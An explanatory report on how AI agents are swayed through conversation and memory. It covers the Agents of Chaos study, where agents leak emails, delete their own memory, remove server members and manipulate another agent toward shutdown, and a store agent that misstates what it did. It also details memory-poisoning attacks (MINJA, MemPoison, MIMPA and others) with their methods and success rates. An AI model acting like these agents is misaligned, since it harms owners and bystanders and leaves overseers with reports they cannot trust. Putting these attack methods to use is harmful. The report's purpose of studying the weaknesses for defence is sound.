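Both agents had the right answer and then abandoned it. The manager had chosen a sensible test, but the software allowed price changes even if nobody had passed it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have failed because its context window had filled with instructions and conversation, making it easier to lose track of its goals and rules. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after the event and did not test it against others. Graham also told the newspaper that the model in the experiment had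 fewer guardrails than the versions of Claude that customers use, so the results probably exaggerate how easily staff could have swayed a commercial product of the time. The article does not mention anyone reversing the second free-for-all before Andon Labs ended the trial.

### Six agents in a laboratory

Claudius had little power beyond its shop, but each agent in *Agents of Chaos* could run any command on its own virtual machine. For this study, in February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents on two servers of the chat platform Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The team encouraged the agents to set up email accounts. Each agent had an owner, who had configured it and could change its permissions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to find weaknesses.

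The study's "non-owners" could talk to an agent but had no administrative authority over it. This put them in much the same position as ordinary employees, although some did not belong to the laboratory. Security was looser than it would be at a careful company. In a later web version of the study, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which stress that its agents are not meant for several users. They also removed default limits on what the agents could run.

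#### Requests from people without authority

One researcher asked two of the agents, Doug and Mira, to list, create and transfer files and run other commands, without involving their owner. They did most of what the researcher asked, even when a request had no apparent purpose. Another researcher approached an agent called Ash about a missing message, rejected its suggested fixes, accused it of breaching privacy and said time was short. The researcher then asked for a table of all the emails received since the previous day. Ash supplied 124 records and, when asked, the contents of nine emails unrelated to the researcher.

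Such disclosures cannot be undone, but the requests did not change the agents themselves. Other requests had lasting effects without changing any belief or instruction. When asked to keep watching a file, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages, they continued for at least nine days. A researcher also pressed Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after asking for confirmation, it reset its own mail software instead. It lost access to email until its owner reinstalled the program, and the message was still in the mailbox.

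A non-owner could also add to an agent's long-term storage just by asking. The agents Doug and Mira each agreed to remember all their conversations with one researcher and created a file to store them. Neither told its owner about the storage it was using. The content was innocuous, but the files grew with every exchange and would have kept growing as long as the researcher kept talking.

#### A borrowed name

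The AI agent Ash had begun treating one non-owner, a researcher, as suspicious and was referring their requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", but Ash detected the impersonation because a Discord user ID stays the same when the display name changes. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation, and this time Ash accepted the display name as proof of identity. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files holding its memory, tool settings and persona, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

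OpenClaw's files preserved this effect. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a companion page to the study, reproduces Ash's memory file from two points during the attack, ten minutes apart. In the second version, the agent was still named "Amber" and the attacker still controlled its memory. Ash got its old name back only in a separate recovery session.

Most organisations would not consider impersonation ordinary interaction, but changing a display name takes no technical skill. Several researchers had tried to pose as the owner and failed before one of them found that a new channel removed the context Ash had relied on to detect impersonation. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions, which would help on Discord but not on a platform without stable IDs.

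#### The constitution

In the case closest to ordinary office work, a researcher suggested to Ash that they write a constitution together for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document was on a website where the researcher could edit it at any time.

The researcher then added holidays. On one, Ash was supposed to speak to different people in different styles, such as pirate jargon. On another, "Agents' Security Test Day", it was supposed to try to make other agents shut down. When the researcher asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution, Ash sent Flux a manipulative email meant to make Flux shut down. The researcher also added a table of banned members with made-up offences and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed people from the server, including one of the study's researchers.

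Ash's memory held only a link to some agreed rules, so an administrator who inspected it would have seen the same entry before and after the researcher changed them. For as long as Ash kept the link, the researcher could continue to influence it, and could redirect that influence without persuading Ash of anything new. A company agent whose notes refer to a shared procedures page has a similar weakness if people without authority over the procedure can edit the page.

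Without being asked, Ash also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, and explained what the constitution was for. One conversation could therefore have affected an agent the researcher had never spoken to.

#### Guilt, and the owner's veto

Ash had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected this and each later offer as inadequate. Under this pressure, Ash deleted the researchers' names from its memory file and daily logs, and then agreed to leave the server. It refused to delete the whole memory file.

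The names stayed deleted from the files, although they were still in the context of the current session. Ash did not keep its promise to leave. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it. After more than an hour, its owner told Ash that the server was Ash's and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay. The owner had enough authority over Ash to end the manipulation with one message, which also explains why impersonating the owner did so much damage.

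### Attempts the agents resisted

Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which the agents resisted manipulation. In one, a researcher tried to get an agent to post a fake system announcement containing encoded instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the instructions and refused to spread them. It also rejected instructions placed in an image, false claims that its safety settings were off, and more than fourteen variations of messages made to look like administrator commands.

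Another agent refused to forge an email's sender address, even when the researcher presented the task as a harmless exercise. Jarvis was apparently more willing to reveal records than to change them. It had disclosed its owner's bank details to a non-owner, but would not alter them in the stored emails when the same person later claimed that the account number was wrong.

Doug and Mira were right to reject an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Their reasoning was weak, though. They checked the claim by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. Each then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation.

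In the last case, the agents used conversation to protect themselves. A researcher had asked both Doug and Mira to move a file; Doug had refused and Mira had complied. When they discussed this in a shared channel, Doug warned that the requests looked like social engineering, which means manipulating someone's trust to get access. Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests from that researcher, which would have denied help to an innocent colleague if Doug had been wrong. Like Ash's constitution, this policy spread from one agent to another through ordinary messages, though their discussion does not show how long it lasted.

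Many of the failed attempts looked like attacks, with encoded text or false administrator commands, while many of the successful ones looked like everyday cooperation. That fits Project Vend, where Claudius refused dangerous requests but gave in to haggling. But the evidence for a general pattern is limited. The worst takeovers involved Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, whereas the two agents that rejected the supposed owner ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so the model may have mattered as much as the approach. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure rather than estimating failure rates, and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Newer models have replaced those used in all three trials, and some of these tricks may no longer work.

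### Agents in working businesses

Anthropic does not appear to have published a third phase of Project Vend, but the project has continued in other forms. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines run by agents in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where customers could make requests over Slack. The machine at Anthropic's headquarters was still running in 2026, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, and Andon Labs also had machines at OpenAI and xAI. Fortune quotes a remark that the Anthropic machine was doing so well six months after installation that it had become "a bit boring". The agent may have improved, but Anthropic's employees had also stopped trying so hard to fool it.

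Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both run by agents that manage human staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna, the agent running the San Francisco shop, hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, lists faults that were Luna's own, including false statements about what it had done and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan.

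Staff at the Stockholm café have corrected their agent in good faith. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas clearly changed what Mona proposed in that conversation, but it is less clear whether they changed its later orders, since Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

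Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of Claude overstepping its limits, including getting around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. None of the categories concerns employees persuading Claude to overstep.

None of these accounts of working agents describes an employee deliberately steering one for private gain, but that is weak evidence that it has not happened. The incidents in the three trials became public because the testers were glad to report what they had done. An employee who had taught a purchasing agent to favour a friend's company would have good reason to keep silent, and the employer might see only routine orders.

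## Experiments on planting false memories through conversation

People talked Claudius into giving away its stock, which showed that conversation can change an agent, but nobody kept a full count of the failed attempts. In controlled experiments, researchers count both successes and failures. They plant false content many times under fixed conditions, then check whether the agent saved it and whether it changed what the agent did later. Success rates range from 0% to more than 90%, depending heavily on how the memory works and what else it contains.

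### Three stages from remark to action

In the purchasing example, Monday's remark has to pass three stages before it affects Thursday's payment. The system has to save the remark and retrieve it when a colleague asks for the payment, and the model then has to act on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides an attack in the same way, into writing, retrieval and use. A failure at any stage ends the attack, so the overall chance of success is a product:

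P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, given stored) × P(acted on, given retrieved)

Each rate after the first covers only the cases that passed the previous stage, so a high rate at one stage is weak evidence that the attack works. If a system saves 99% of false statements but retrieves only 10% of those for a relevant request, and the model acts on half of the retrieved statements, the attack works about 5% of the time.

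The formula also helps explain why some agents are easier to influence. Hermes loads its saved notes without a search, and Claude Tag seems to do the same. In such agents the retrieval term is close to 1, so only the other two stages are likely to stop a false note. An agent that has to search its memory has some protection because the search may miss the false note, but it may also miss true ones.

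Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, measured all three stages in the same trials. Their attack, MIMPA, targets a team of three AI agents that answers multiple-choice questions. Each agent first answers alone, then reads the other two answers and may revise its own. The majority answer becomes the team's answer. Whenever the team is right, the system saves the whole discussion to a shared memory. Before each new question, it shows all three agents the three saved discussions that most resemble that question.

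The insider in this study is a malicious AI agent on a team of three. It can affect the memory only by taking part in discussions, as a human employee might. But few employees could plan as precisely as this agent, which aims from the start to make the team give a particular wrong answer to a particular future question.

The malicious agent chooses up to three of the ten questions that come before its target. It answers them correctly and adds a false statement about the target question, worded to be irrelevant to the question being answered. The team still gets the right answer, so the system saves the discussion with the false statement in it.

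On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, a team running on the small model GPT-5.4 nano answered 83 of 100 questions correctly without an attack. Ahn and Chang's percentages imply that the system saved the false statement in 82 of those 83 cases and retrieved it in 71, and the team then gave the attacker's answer in 27. The formula gives a success rate of 0.988 × 0.866 × 0.380 = 0.325, or 32.5%.

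They then replaced the simple memory with G-Memory, which draws general lessons from past discussions and shows the agents only one full discussion instead of three. The attack's success rate fell to 22.2%, or 0.951 × 0.558 × 0.419. The last term is slightly higher than before, so the drop came almost entirely from retrieval. With only one discussion shown, a harmless one was probably retrieved in place of a poisoned one more often.

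### The same claim, made directly or recalled

Ahn and Chang also tested whether a false claim is more persuasive when it comes from memory. They ran three versions of the attack with the simple memory, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In one version, the malicious agent made its claim during the discussion with nothing planted beforehand, and the team switched to the wrong answer in 18.1% of cases. In another, the team's memory also held the claim and the malicious agent pointed to it, and the team switched in 79.5% of cases.

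In the third version, an honest agent replaced the malicious one for the target question, so only the planted record could mislead the team. The record still misled the team in 60.2% of cases. This test is harder than the other two because the record alone has to mislead two honest agents to produce a majority, while a malicious agent has to convert only one.

Some of the agents followed the record even though they had worked out the right answer. One agent correctly calculated a net price of $4,210.78, then chose $4,738.42 because the recalled guidance appeared to cover the question. Ahn and Chang attribute this to where the record seems to come from. The other agents treat a colleague's claim as open to dispute, but they treat the same claim as the team's experience once it appears in the record of a success. That success confirmed only the answer to the earlier question, and nobody had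 checked the rest of the discussion.

Provenance may not fully explain the gap. The system told the agents that every record came from a verified success, so a memory without that label might have less influence. The agents also received the record before they had answered, but received the direct claim only after giving a first answer. The experiment does not separate the effects of label and timing. TruthfulQA's questions had only two options in this test, so any mistake counted as a successful attack, but the gap was just as wide on four-option medical questions, at 79.1% against 11.9%, so the two-option format can't explain it.

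Recall had a much smaller advantage with G-Memory. On TruthfulQA, the planted record alone succeeded in 13.9% of cases, compared with 25.3% for the direct claim. Much of that shortfall arose because the system retrieved the record only about half the time. When the agents did receive the record, it seems to have misled them about as often as a direct claim.

A model that rejects a colleague's false claim may still accept it once it is stored in memory. Ahn and Chang repeated the tests with Gemma 4 31B, a larger model. Its agents accepted the direct claim on only 2.1% of the TruthfulQA questions, but the full attack succeeded on 92.6% of them when the agents used the simple memory.

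A workplace agent that saves records of completed jobs could have the same weakness. If the purchaser mentions the approval rule while the agent is preparing an order, the agent might save the remark as part of a job that went well. But Ahn and Chang tested only multiple-choice questions, with no tools and no people, so their percentages can't be applied here.

### Ordinary queries to a shared memory

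*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by a regular user of a shared agent. The attacker can send queries and read the replies, but cannot edit the agent's memory or alter anyone else's queries. This attacker's position is more like an employee's than the MIMPA attacker's is. The agents tested in the paper save past queries with the reasoning used to answer them, and use similar past cases as worked examples for new queries.

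In the medical version, the attacker wants anyone who asks about patient A to get patient B's data. The attacker asks normal questions about patient A but adds an explanation implying that B's file is now the right place to look. The agent follows this explanation in its reasoning, and the system saves the exchange. Over several queries, the attacker gradually removes the explanation. The agent keeps substituting B for A because its earlier answers serve as examples. The memory then holds normal-looking questions about patient A paired with reasoning about patient B, and a clinician's question about patient A can retrieve those exchanges.

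Dong and colleagues tested this on agents that searched medical records, shopped online and answered exam questions, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries put the false reasoning into memory. Afterwards, 76.8% of other users' queries on the chosen subject led to the attacker's reasoning. This rate ranged from 57% on one medical database to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o. The 76.8% already covers all three stages, so it should not be multiplied by the 98.2%.

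The damage would have been hard to notice from queries on subjects the attacker had not chosen. Average performance on those queries fell by less than two percentage points for the medical and shopping agents, but by ten points for the exam agent.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The medical agent's memory started with four records and the others started empty. For each subject, Dong and colleagues mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with just 30 or 50 ordinary ones. The medical and exam agents also saved every exchange, even when the answer was wrong.

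When Dong and colleagues increased the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical database, MIMIC-III, but stayed at 88.9% on the other medical database and 97.8% for the shopping agent. They suggest that the rate fell on MIMIC-III because its queries were short and so alike that legitimate records crowded out the false ones.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the medical attack under conditions they considered more realistic. When the agent started with an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the agent started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama.

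The two models seem to have resisted the attack at different stages. On GPT-4o-mini, the legitimate records resembled the clinician's question more closely, so they took the place of false ones. On Llama, the false material still got in more than 99% of the time but did not change the answers. Sunil and colleagues suggest that Llama followed the correct examples that appeared alongside the false ones.

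Increasing the number of attack queries from two to four made little difference. But when the agent retrieved ten records for each question instead of three, the attack's success rate rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. A memory with six legitimate records and four from attack queries would hold only ten records, so the agent would retrieve all of them.

This replication seriously challenges MINJA's headline rate but does not settle what would happen in a working system. It covered one pair of patients and one question, asked after 50 differently worded attacks. It also used weaker models and far fewer attack queries than the original, and it matched records by counting the letters that differ between two texts, whereas the original mostly compared embeddings.

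Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack in this way. But the size of the memory may matter less than the number of legitimate records on the same subject as the false one. A false statement about a busy supplier would compete with many true records, while one about a supplier the company took on last week might compete with none. A malicious insider could choose such a subject deliberately, and a well-meaning one might get the facts about the new supplier wrong because nobody has recorded them yet.

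### Memories that select and rewrite

MINJA's medical and exam agents saved whole exchanges, but many newer memory systems extract a few facts from a conversation and reword them. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this extra step stops an attack. The tests used A-Mem and Mem0, both described above, and a similar system called LangMem. Each memory held 2,000 harmless entries before the attack.

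MINJA did poorly here, succeeding in 1% to 26% of tests. The extraction step often dropped part of the false reasoning or split it into separate notes, so a later search could not recover all of it. Even in a plain store that kept every word, MINJA succeeded in only 6% to 45% of tests. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because Wang and colleagues normally allowed each attack one poisoned entry, and MINJA relies on building up many.

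Their own attack, MemPoison, needed only one turn of conversation and succeeded in 77% to 95% of tests on the same three systems. It links the false content to a trigger, an unusual phrase that later brings that content to the top of the search results. The attacker words the trigger and the content as a single connected fact so that the extraction step keeps them together. The attacker also makes the trigger look like a proper name, because a model that rewrites text tends to leave names unchanged. Without the connection between trigger and content, the attack on Mem0 failed completely.

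After the note was planted, the system went through 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which it merged, updated or discarded memories. The attack still worked at least 90% of the time.

An attacker could not produce these results through ordinary conversation, because they have to compute the trigger with software and a later query has to contain it. A colleague would be unlikely to type the trigger by chance, so the attacker would need another way to get it into a query, such as hiding it in a document that the agent reads. Wang and colleagues mention Claude Tag as an example of this kind of shared memory, but they did not test it.

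One of their comparison tests is more relevant to an employee's remark. They stated the false content in normal conversation without any trigger, and the three systems saved it in 87% to 100% of attempts. It never came up in response to the test questions, which is unsurprising because they were not about it. The result suggests that selective memory systems readily save a plain false statement, but it doesn't show how often a colleague's question on the same subject would retrieve it. Pluto Security's test of a single planted fact on Claude Tag is closer to that situation.

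A single-message attack can also require much more than permission to chat. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker has full access to the agent's underlying model and uses it to compute an effective command. On the MemoryOS system, later questions retrieved the planted record at most 35.4% of the time. The highest attack success rate was 76.6%, which evidently counts only cases where the record was retrieved. Even if both maximums came from the same test, the overall success rate would be about 27%.

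#### Which model decides what to save

Wang and colleagues also attacked a live installation of Hermes through its normal chat interface by presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models they tried, in 71% of tests with GPT-5.4 and in 12% with Claude Opus 4.6.

The attack had succeeded 88% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier test, where a separate memory system decided what to save and Claude only wrote the answers. On Hermes, Claude did both, and it saved the false preference in only 20% of attempts. It was much less cautious about using the preference once it was saved. The attack succeeded in 12% of all attempts, or roughly three-fifths of those in which Claude had saved the preference.

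### False content from documents and tools

The remaining experiments plant false content in something the agent reads. An outsider could do this, but so could an employee who edits a shared file. The rates from these experiments do not apply directly to chat messages.

Dash and colleagues used this route in their benchmark, MPBench. Averaged over OpenClaw and Hermes, the agents saved the malicious content in 50.46% of cases and acted on 41.05% of what they had saved. The researchers call the first figure the attack success rate, although it measures only whether the agents saved the content.

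One type of attack in MPBench resembles MIMPA. A document falsely describes the agent completing a task successfully, to get the agent to repeat the procedure. Hermes saved 73% of these accounts but acted on only 35% of those it saved, compared with 86% for outright instructions to remember something. False memories are therefore not always most persuasive when presented as past successes. MIMPA may have worked better because its false statements were inside records of real successes, which the system described as verified.

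In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents, web pages and similar material to make personal assistants save false information about their users. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, it saved 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs. The rate fell to 75.0% when a separate program managed the memory.

They tested the later stages separately, in a new conversation with the document removed. With GPT-5.5, the system retrieved the false memory in 92% to 96% of cases when the user raised a related subject. The model then acted on it in 54% of conversational cases and 79% of cases involving actions with tools. When the subject was unrelated, retrieval fell to 6% for conversational memories and 13% for memories about actions.

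Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective about what it saved. When it controlled its own memory, it saved 64.2% of the false preferences and beliefs but only 6.5% of the memories meant to change how it used tools. Once such a memory was stored and came up in a relevant task, however, Sonnet acted on it 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved much the same way on Hermes, so for both models most of the protection came before a memory was saved.

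The wording of the document also made a large difference. Pulipaka and colleagues had one language model repeatedly rewrite the attack while another criticised it. When they simply put the false information in a fake user review, GPT-5.5 saved it 4.2% of the time. The software around the model mattered too. GPT-5.5 saved much less when they presented documents and memory tools to it the way Claude's or Gemini's software does.

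An employee may not need such careful wording. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested whether two of their defences interfered with normal use by having users ask directly for something to be saved. All the models still complied at high rates. An employee's request to save a false statement would look like one of these requests.

### False memories over many later tasks

Most of these experiments plant false content in a memory that is nearly empty or full of unrelated material, and then test it briefly. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single piece of false content through as many as 60 tasks, including email, banking and travel bookings. The agent received the content in a tool's output, usually during its first task. The main tests used GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest model in any of the experiments described here.

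Without any special optimisation of the attack, four of the five memory systems saved the false content in at least 97% of runs, and Mem0 did so in 61%. Only 8% to 21% of later tasks went wrong, depending on the system. Much of this drop occurred at retrieval. One system, Graphiti, saved the content almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the false text exactly, but its search returned a list of extracted facts that did not include it.

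They then gave the agents a history of about 50 harmless sessions before the attack. Four systems still saved the false content more than 95% of the time, but it now affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. The largest change was in Letta, which always keeps a small core of important memories in view. It had been among the most vulnerable systems when it started empty, but with a history in place, the false content rarely reached the core and none of the later tasks went wrong.

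This result, from a newer model and much larger histories, supports Sunil and colleagues' finding that legitimate records offer protection. It also suggests that a workplace agent is easiest to influence soon after a company installs it, which is when staff are most likely to be teaching it how the company works.

The low rates per task can be misleading over a long period. On a system called Memora, 5.3% of later tasks went wrong, but 45% of the runs had at least one such failure. The second figure matters more to an organisation that cares about a single wrong payment.

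False content could also multiply, because when an agent acted on it, the system saved a record of the task that might repeat the error. On A-Mem, about 40% of the later tasks that retrieved false content retrieved at least one of these copies, sometimes together with the original. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories can make an instruction look like an established requirement. In the purchasing example, the agent could treat the first payment made without a second approval as a precedent for the next one, and deleting the purchaser's original remark would not remove the record of that payment.

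### The rates side by side

The studies count success differently, so the figures in the last column of the table cannot be used to rank the attacks. Some are shares of individual questions, others are shares of later tasks, and several cover only questions about the subject of the false memory. In the first four rows, the attacker takes part in the conversation with only a participant's normal permissions, although MemPoison also requires software to compute its trigger.

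| Study | Attacker's access | Models tested | False content stored | Later behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues (MINJA) | A regular user's queries to a shared memory | GPT-4, GPT-4o | 98.2% on average | 76.8% of queries on the chosen subject |
| Sunil and colleagues | The same, with six legitimate records already in memory | GPT-4o-mini; Llama-3.1-8B | 26.67%; 99.95% | 6.67%; 0% |
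| Wang and colleagues (MemPoison) | One chat turn with a computed trigger; 2,000 harmless entries in memory | GPT-4o-mini in the main tests, plus newer models | 91–100% | 77–95% of queries containing the trigger |
| Ahn and Chang (MIMPA) | An AI team member's normal contributions | GPT-5.4 nano; Gemma 4 31B | 95–100% on GPT-5.4 nano | 22–80%; 49–93% |
| Tian and colleagues (InjecMEM) | One message, plus full access to the underlying model | Models whose weights the attacker can read | Retrieved in up to 35.4% of later questions | Up to 76.6% of cases where retrieved |
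| Dash and colleagues (MPBench) | Outside content that the agent reads | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.46% on average | 41.05% of stored cases |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | An outside document | Six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5–99.8% | 3–74% on related subjects, all stages combined |
| Yang and colleagues (MemoryDojo) | One tool result, after about 50 harmless sessions | GPT-5.6 Luna | 48–100% | 0–5.3% of later tasks |

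## How many small influences add up over time

An agent can change a little each week in response to remarks nobody would call an attack. A brief test of one planted claim would miss this gradual change, which researchers call drift. At least three processes can cause it.

Slanted records can accumulate in long-term memory until they shape much of what the agent recalls about a subject. A long conversation or a lot of reading can also change the opinions a model states or the actions it takes, while the text remains in its context window. An agent that remembers someone can become more inclined to agree with them, which is a form of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy). None of this changes the model's weights.

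### Slanted records about one subject

Suppose an agent holds 20 sound records about a supplier and retrieves three records about that supplier, at random, whenever someone asks about it. An employee who favours the supplier starts adding slanted remarks. If the employee adds *s* of them, the chance that the agent retrieves at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − C(20, 3) / C(20 + s, 3)

Here C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three records from n.

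| Slanted records added | Share of all records | Chance that at least one of the three is slanted | Chance that most of the three are slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 33% | 72% | 25% |

With ten remarks, the employee supplies a third of the records, but at least one of those records appears in nearly three-quarters of the requests. How much this matters depends on whether one slanted record can sway the model or a majority is needed.

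In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that models differ in how they respond as the share of biased memories grows. They gave agents memories of a user's private habits, then had them choose settings for an unrelated professional task. For example, a user's habit of skimming novels should not lead an agent to pick "quick" over "comprehensive" validation before it merges a large product catalogue. In one test, the researchers varied the share of memories that expressed impatience. With none, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each moved about 7% of the critical settings to a worse value. Gemini's rate jumped to 88% when a quarter of the memories expressed impatience, and adding more made almost no difference. GPT-5.4's rate rose gradually, reaching 31% when all the memories expressed impatience.

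The employee would mainly need to get a model like Gemini to read one slanted record, while the mix of records would matter more for a model like GPT-5.4. These figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use, because the researchers repeatedly refined their scenarios to produce as much drift as possible.

#### What real retrieval changes

A real memory search favours records that resemble the request, so the odds in the table can be far too low or far too high. A slanted remark worded like a question colleagues often ask may come up nearly every time, while one about delivery dates may never come up when someone asks about prices. In *ER-MIA*, Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026) exploit this by planting several false records that closely resemble true ones. They argue that planting several makes the agent more likely to retrieve at least one, and that records retrieved together reinforce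 each other. *MemoryGraft* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o, where a small number of poisoned records made up a large fraction of the past experiences retrieved for ordinary tasks.

Similarity search also usually returns the same records for the same question if the memory hasn't changed, so a slanted record tends to affect every answer to that question or none of them. If the agent drew records at random instead, a single slanted record would have a 79% chance of coming up at least once in ten requests. An agent that keeps all its notes in view, as Claude Tag seems to, doesn't select records at all.

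*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that memory systems may merge or delete records, so the number of records can change too. If a system merges ten slanted remarks into one record, the agent has fewer slanted records, but the merged one may read like an established fact.

Summarising can introduce a slant that nobody intended. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes "semantic drift", in which the meaning of a memory shifts because each round of summarising loses some detail. For example, a later summary may drop a hedge that the first one kept.

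### Harmless entries that work together

The employee's remarks don't have to be false, or even obviously favourable. *MemIncept*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes an attack built from several queries that each look harmless. As in MINJA, the attacker can only send queries, which the agent then stores.

Software generates the set of queries and improves it in two ways. A forward pass checks that the queries together lead the agent to the outcome the attacker wants. A backward pass keeps them close in meaning to questions other users are likely to ask, so the agent will retrieve the resulting records. Single-record attacks usually have to trade one aim against the other, because a record strong enough to change the agent's behaviour tends to look malicious.

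The attack clearly outperformed single-record attacks across several kinds of agent. Its success rates were comparable to those of openly malicious records, yet automated filters and human inspectors both had difficulty flagging it. "Comparable" doesn't specify the size of the effect, and an employee without the software would probably do worse. But someone who knows the business can achieve some of the same effect just by choosing what to mention.

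In the purchasing example, an employee might tell the agent one week that the supplier has never sent a wrong invoice. The next week they might mention that second approvals took nine days last month, and later that small suppliers suffer when the company pays late. All three remarks could be true. Together they make a case for paying this supplier without a second approval, even though nobody has proposed doing so.

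A filter that judges each message separately would find a compliment, a statistic and a general observation. None contains a command or a falsehood, and the filter would not connect them. A stricter filter would not help much, since it would also reject the ordinary remarks that make the agent useful. Software could detect the pattern only by comparing what people have said about the supplier over several weeks. It would also need some information about what they had left out, such as the fraud that led the company to require second approvals.

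#### Honest colleagues with the same bias

Five buyers who like the supplier could produce the same records without planning anything, if each mentions the deliveries that went well and forgets the late ones. The names attached to the records would not reveal the bias either, because five people who agree look like independent confirmation, even if they all formed their opinion in the same conversation.

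*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes this problem, under the name "consensus bias", as one of the patterns it tests. The researchers gave nine models a memory that mixed sound and misleading entries, then asked three rounds of related questions on subjects such as health and finance, adding each answer to the memory. In some runs, they also stored feedback from a simulated user who was short-sighted but not malicious, and who praised risky shortcuts and complained when safe advice was inconvenient.

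On these questions, the nine models gave unsafe answers an average of 76% of the time in the first round. With the feedback, the rate rose to 84% in the second round and 86% in the third. Without it, the rate was 75% in the third round. GPT-5 changed most, from 49% to 78%. People's approval of an agent's flawed answers therefore made it steadily worse, while the answers alone did not. The high starting rate came largely from the misleading entries already in memory, since the three models that were also tested without a memory did much better that way.

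A second set of tasks, which involved tools, shows why such experiments need a control to distinguish drift from harder tasks. The failure rate rose from round to round even without feedback. It also rose by about 11 percentage points when Xie and colleagues tested two of the models without memory, apparently because the later tasks were harder.

### Long conversations and changing opinions

A model's views can also change within a single long session. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer potentially unsafe requests, then asked again after each model had discussed the matter with another model. In debates, the two models argued opposite sides. In the persuasion test, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's position with a particular technique,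 such as supplying relevant facts.

The researchers measured actions separately, either by asking the model what it would do or by having it choose between tools that implied different positions. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's position changed.

| Model | Stated opinion, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated opinion, after persuasion with facts | Action, after persuasion with facts |
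|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its stated opinions, so asking an agent what it thinks is a poor way to tell whether it will act differently. In conversations of two to ten rounds with GPT-5 and Claude, stated opinions shifted early and then levelled off, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. The topics were ones models often disagree on, and the persuader was always another model, so a colleague arguing about an approval rule might be more or less persuasive.

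Reading had a smaller effect. Six models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, with nobody trying to persuade them. They then changed their stated position on 7% to 27% of political questions and their actions on 9% to 26%. Geng and colleagues found that blanking out the sentences closest in meaning to each question made no consistent difference, and they suggest that the general framing of a text matters more than any particular claim in it. If that holds for office documents, checking an agent's reading for false statements about suppliers would miss some of the influence.

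#### Early shifts and long plateaus

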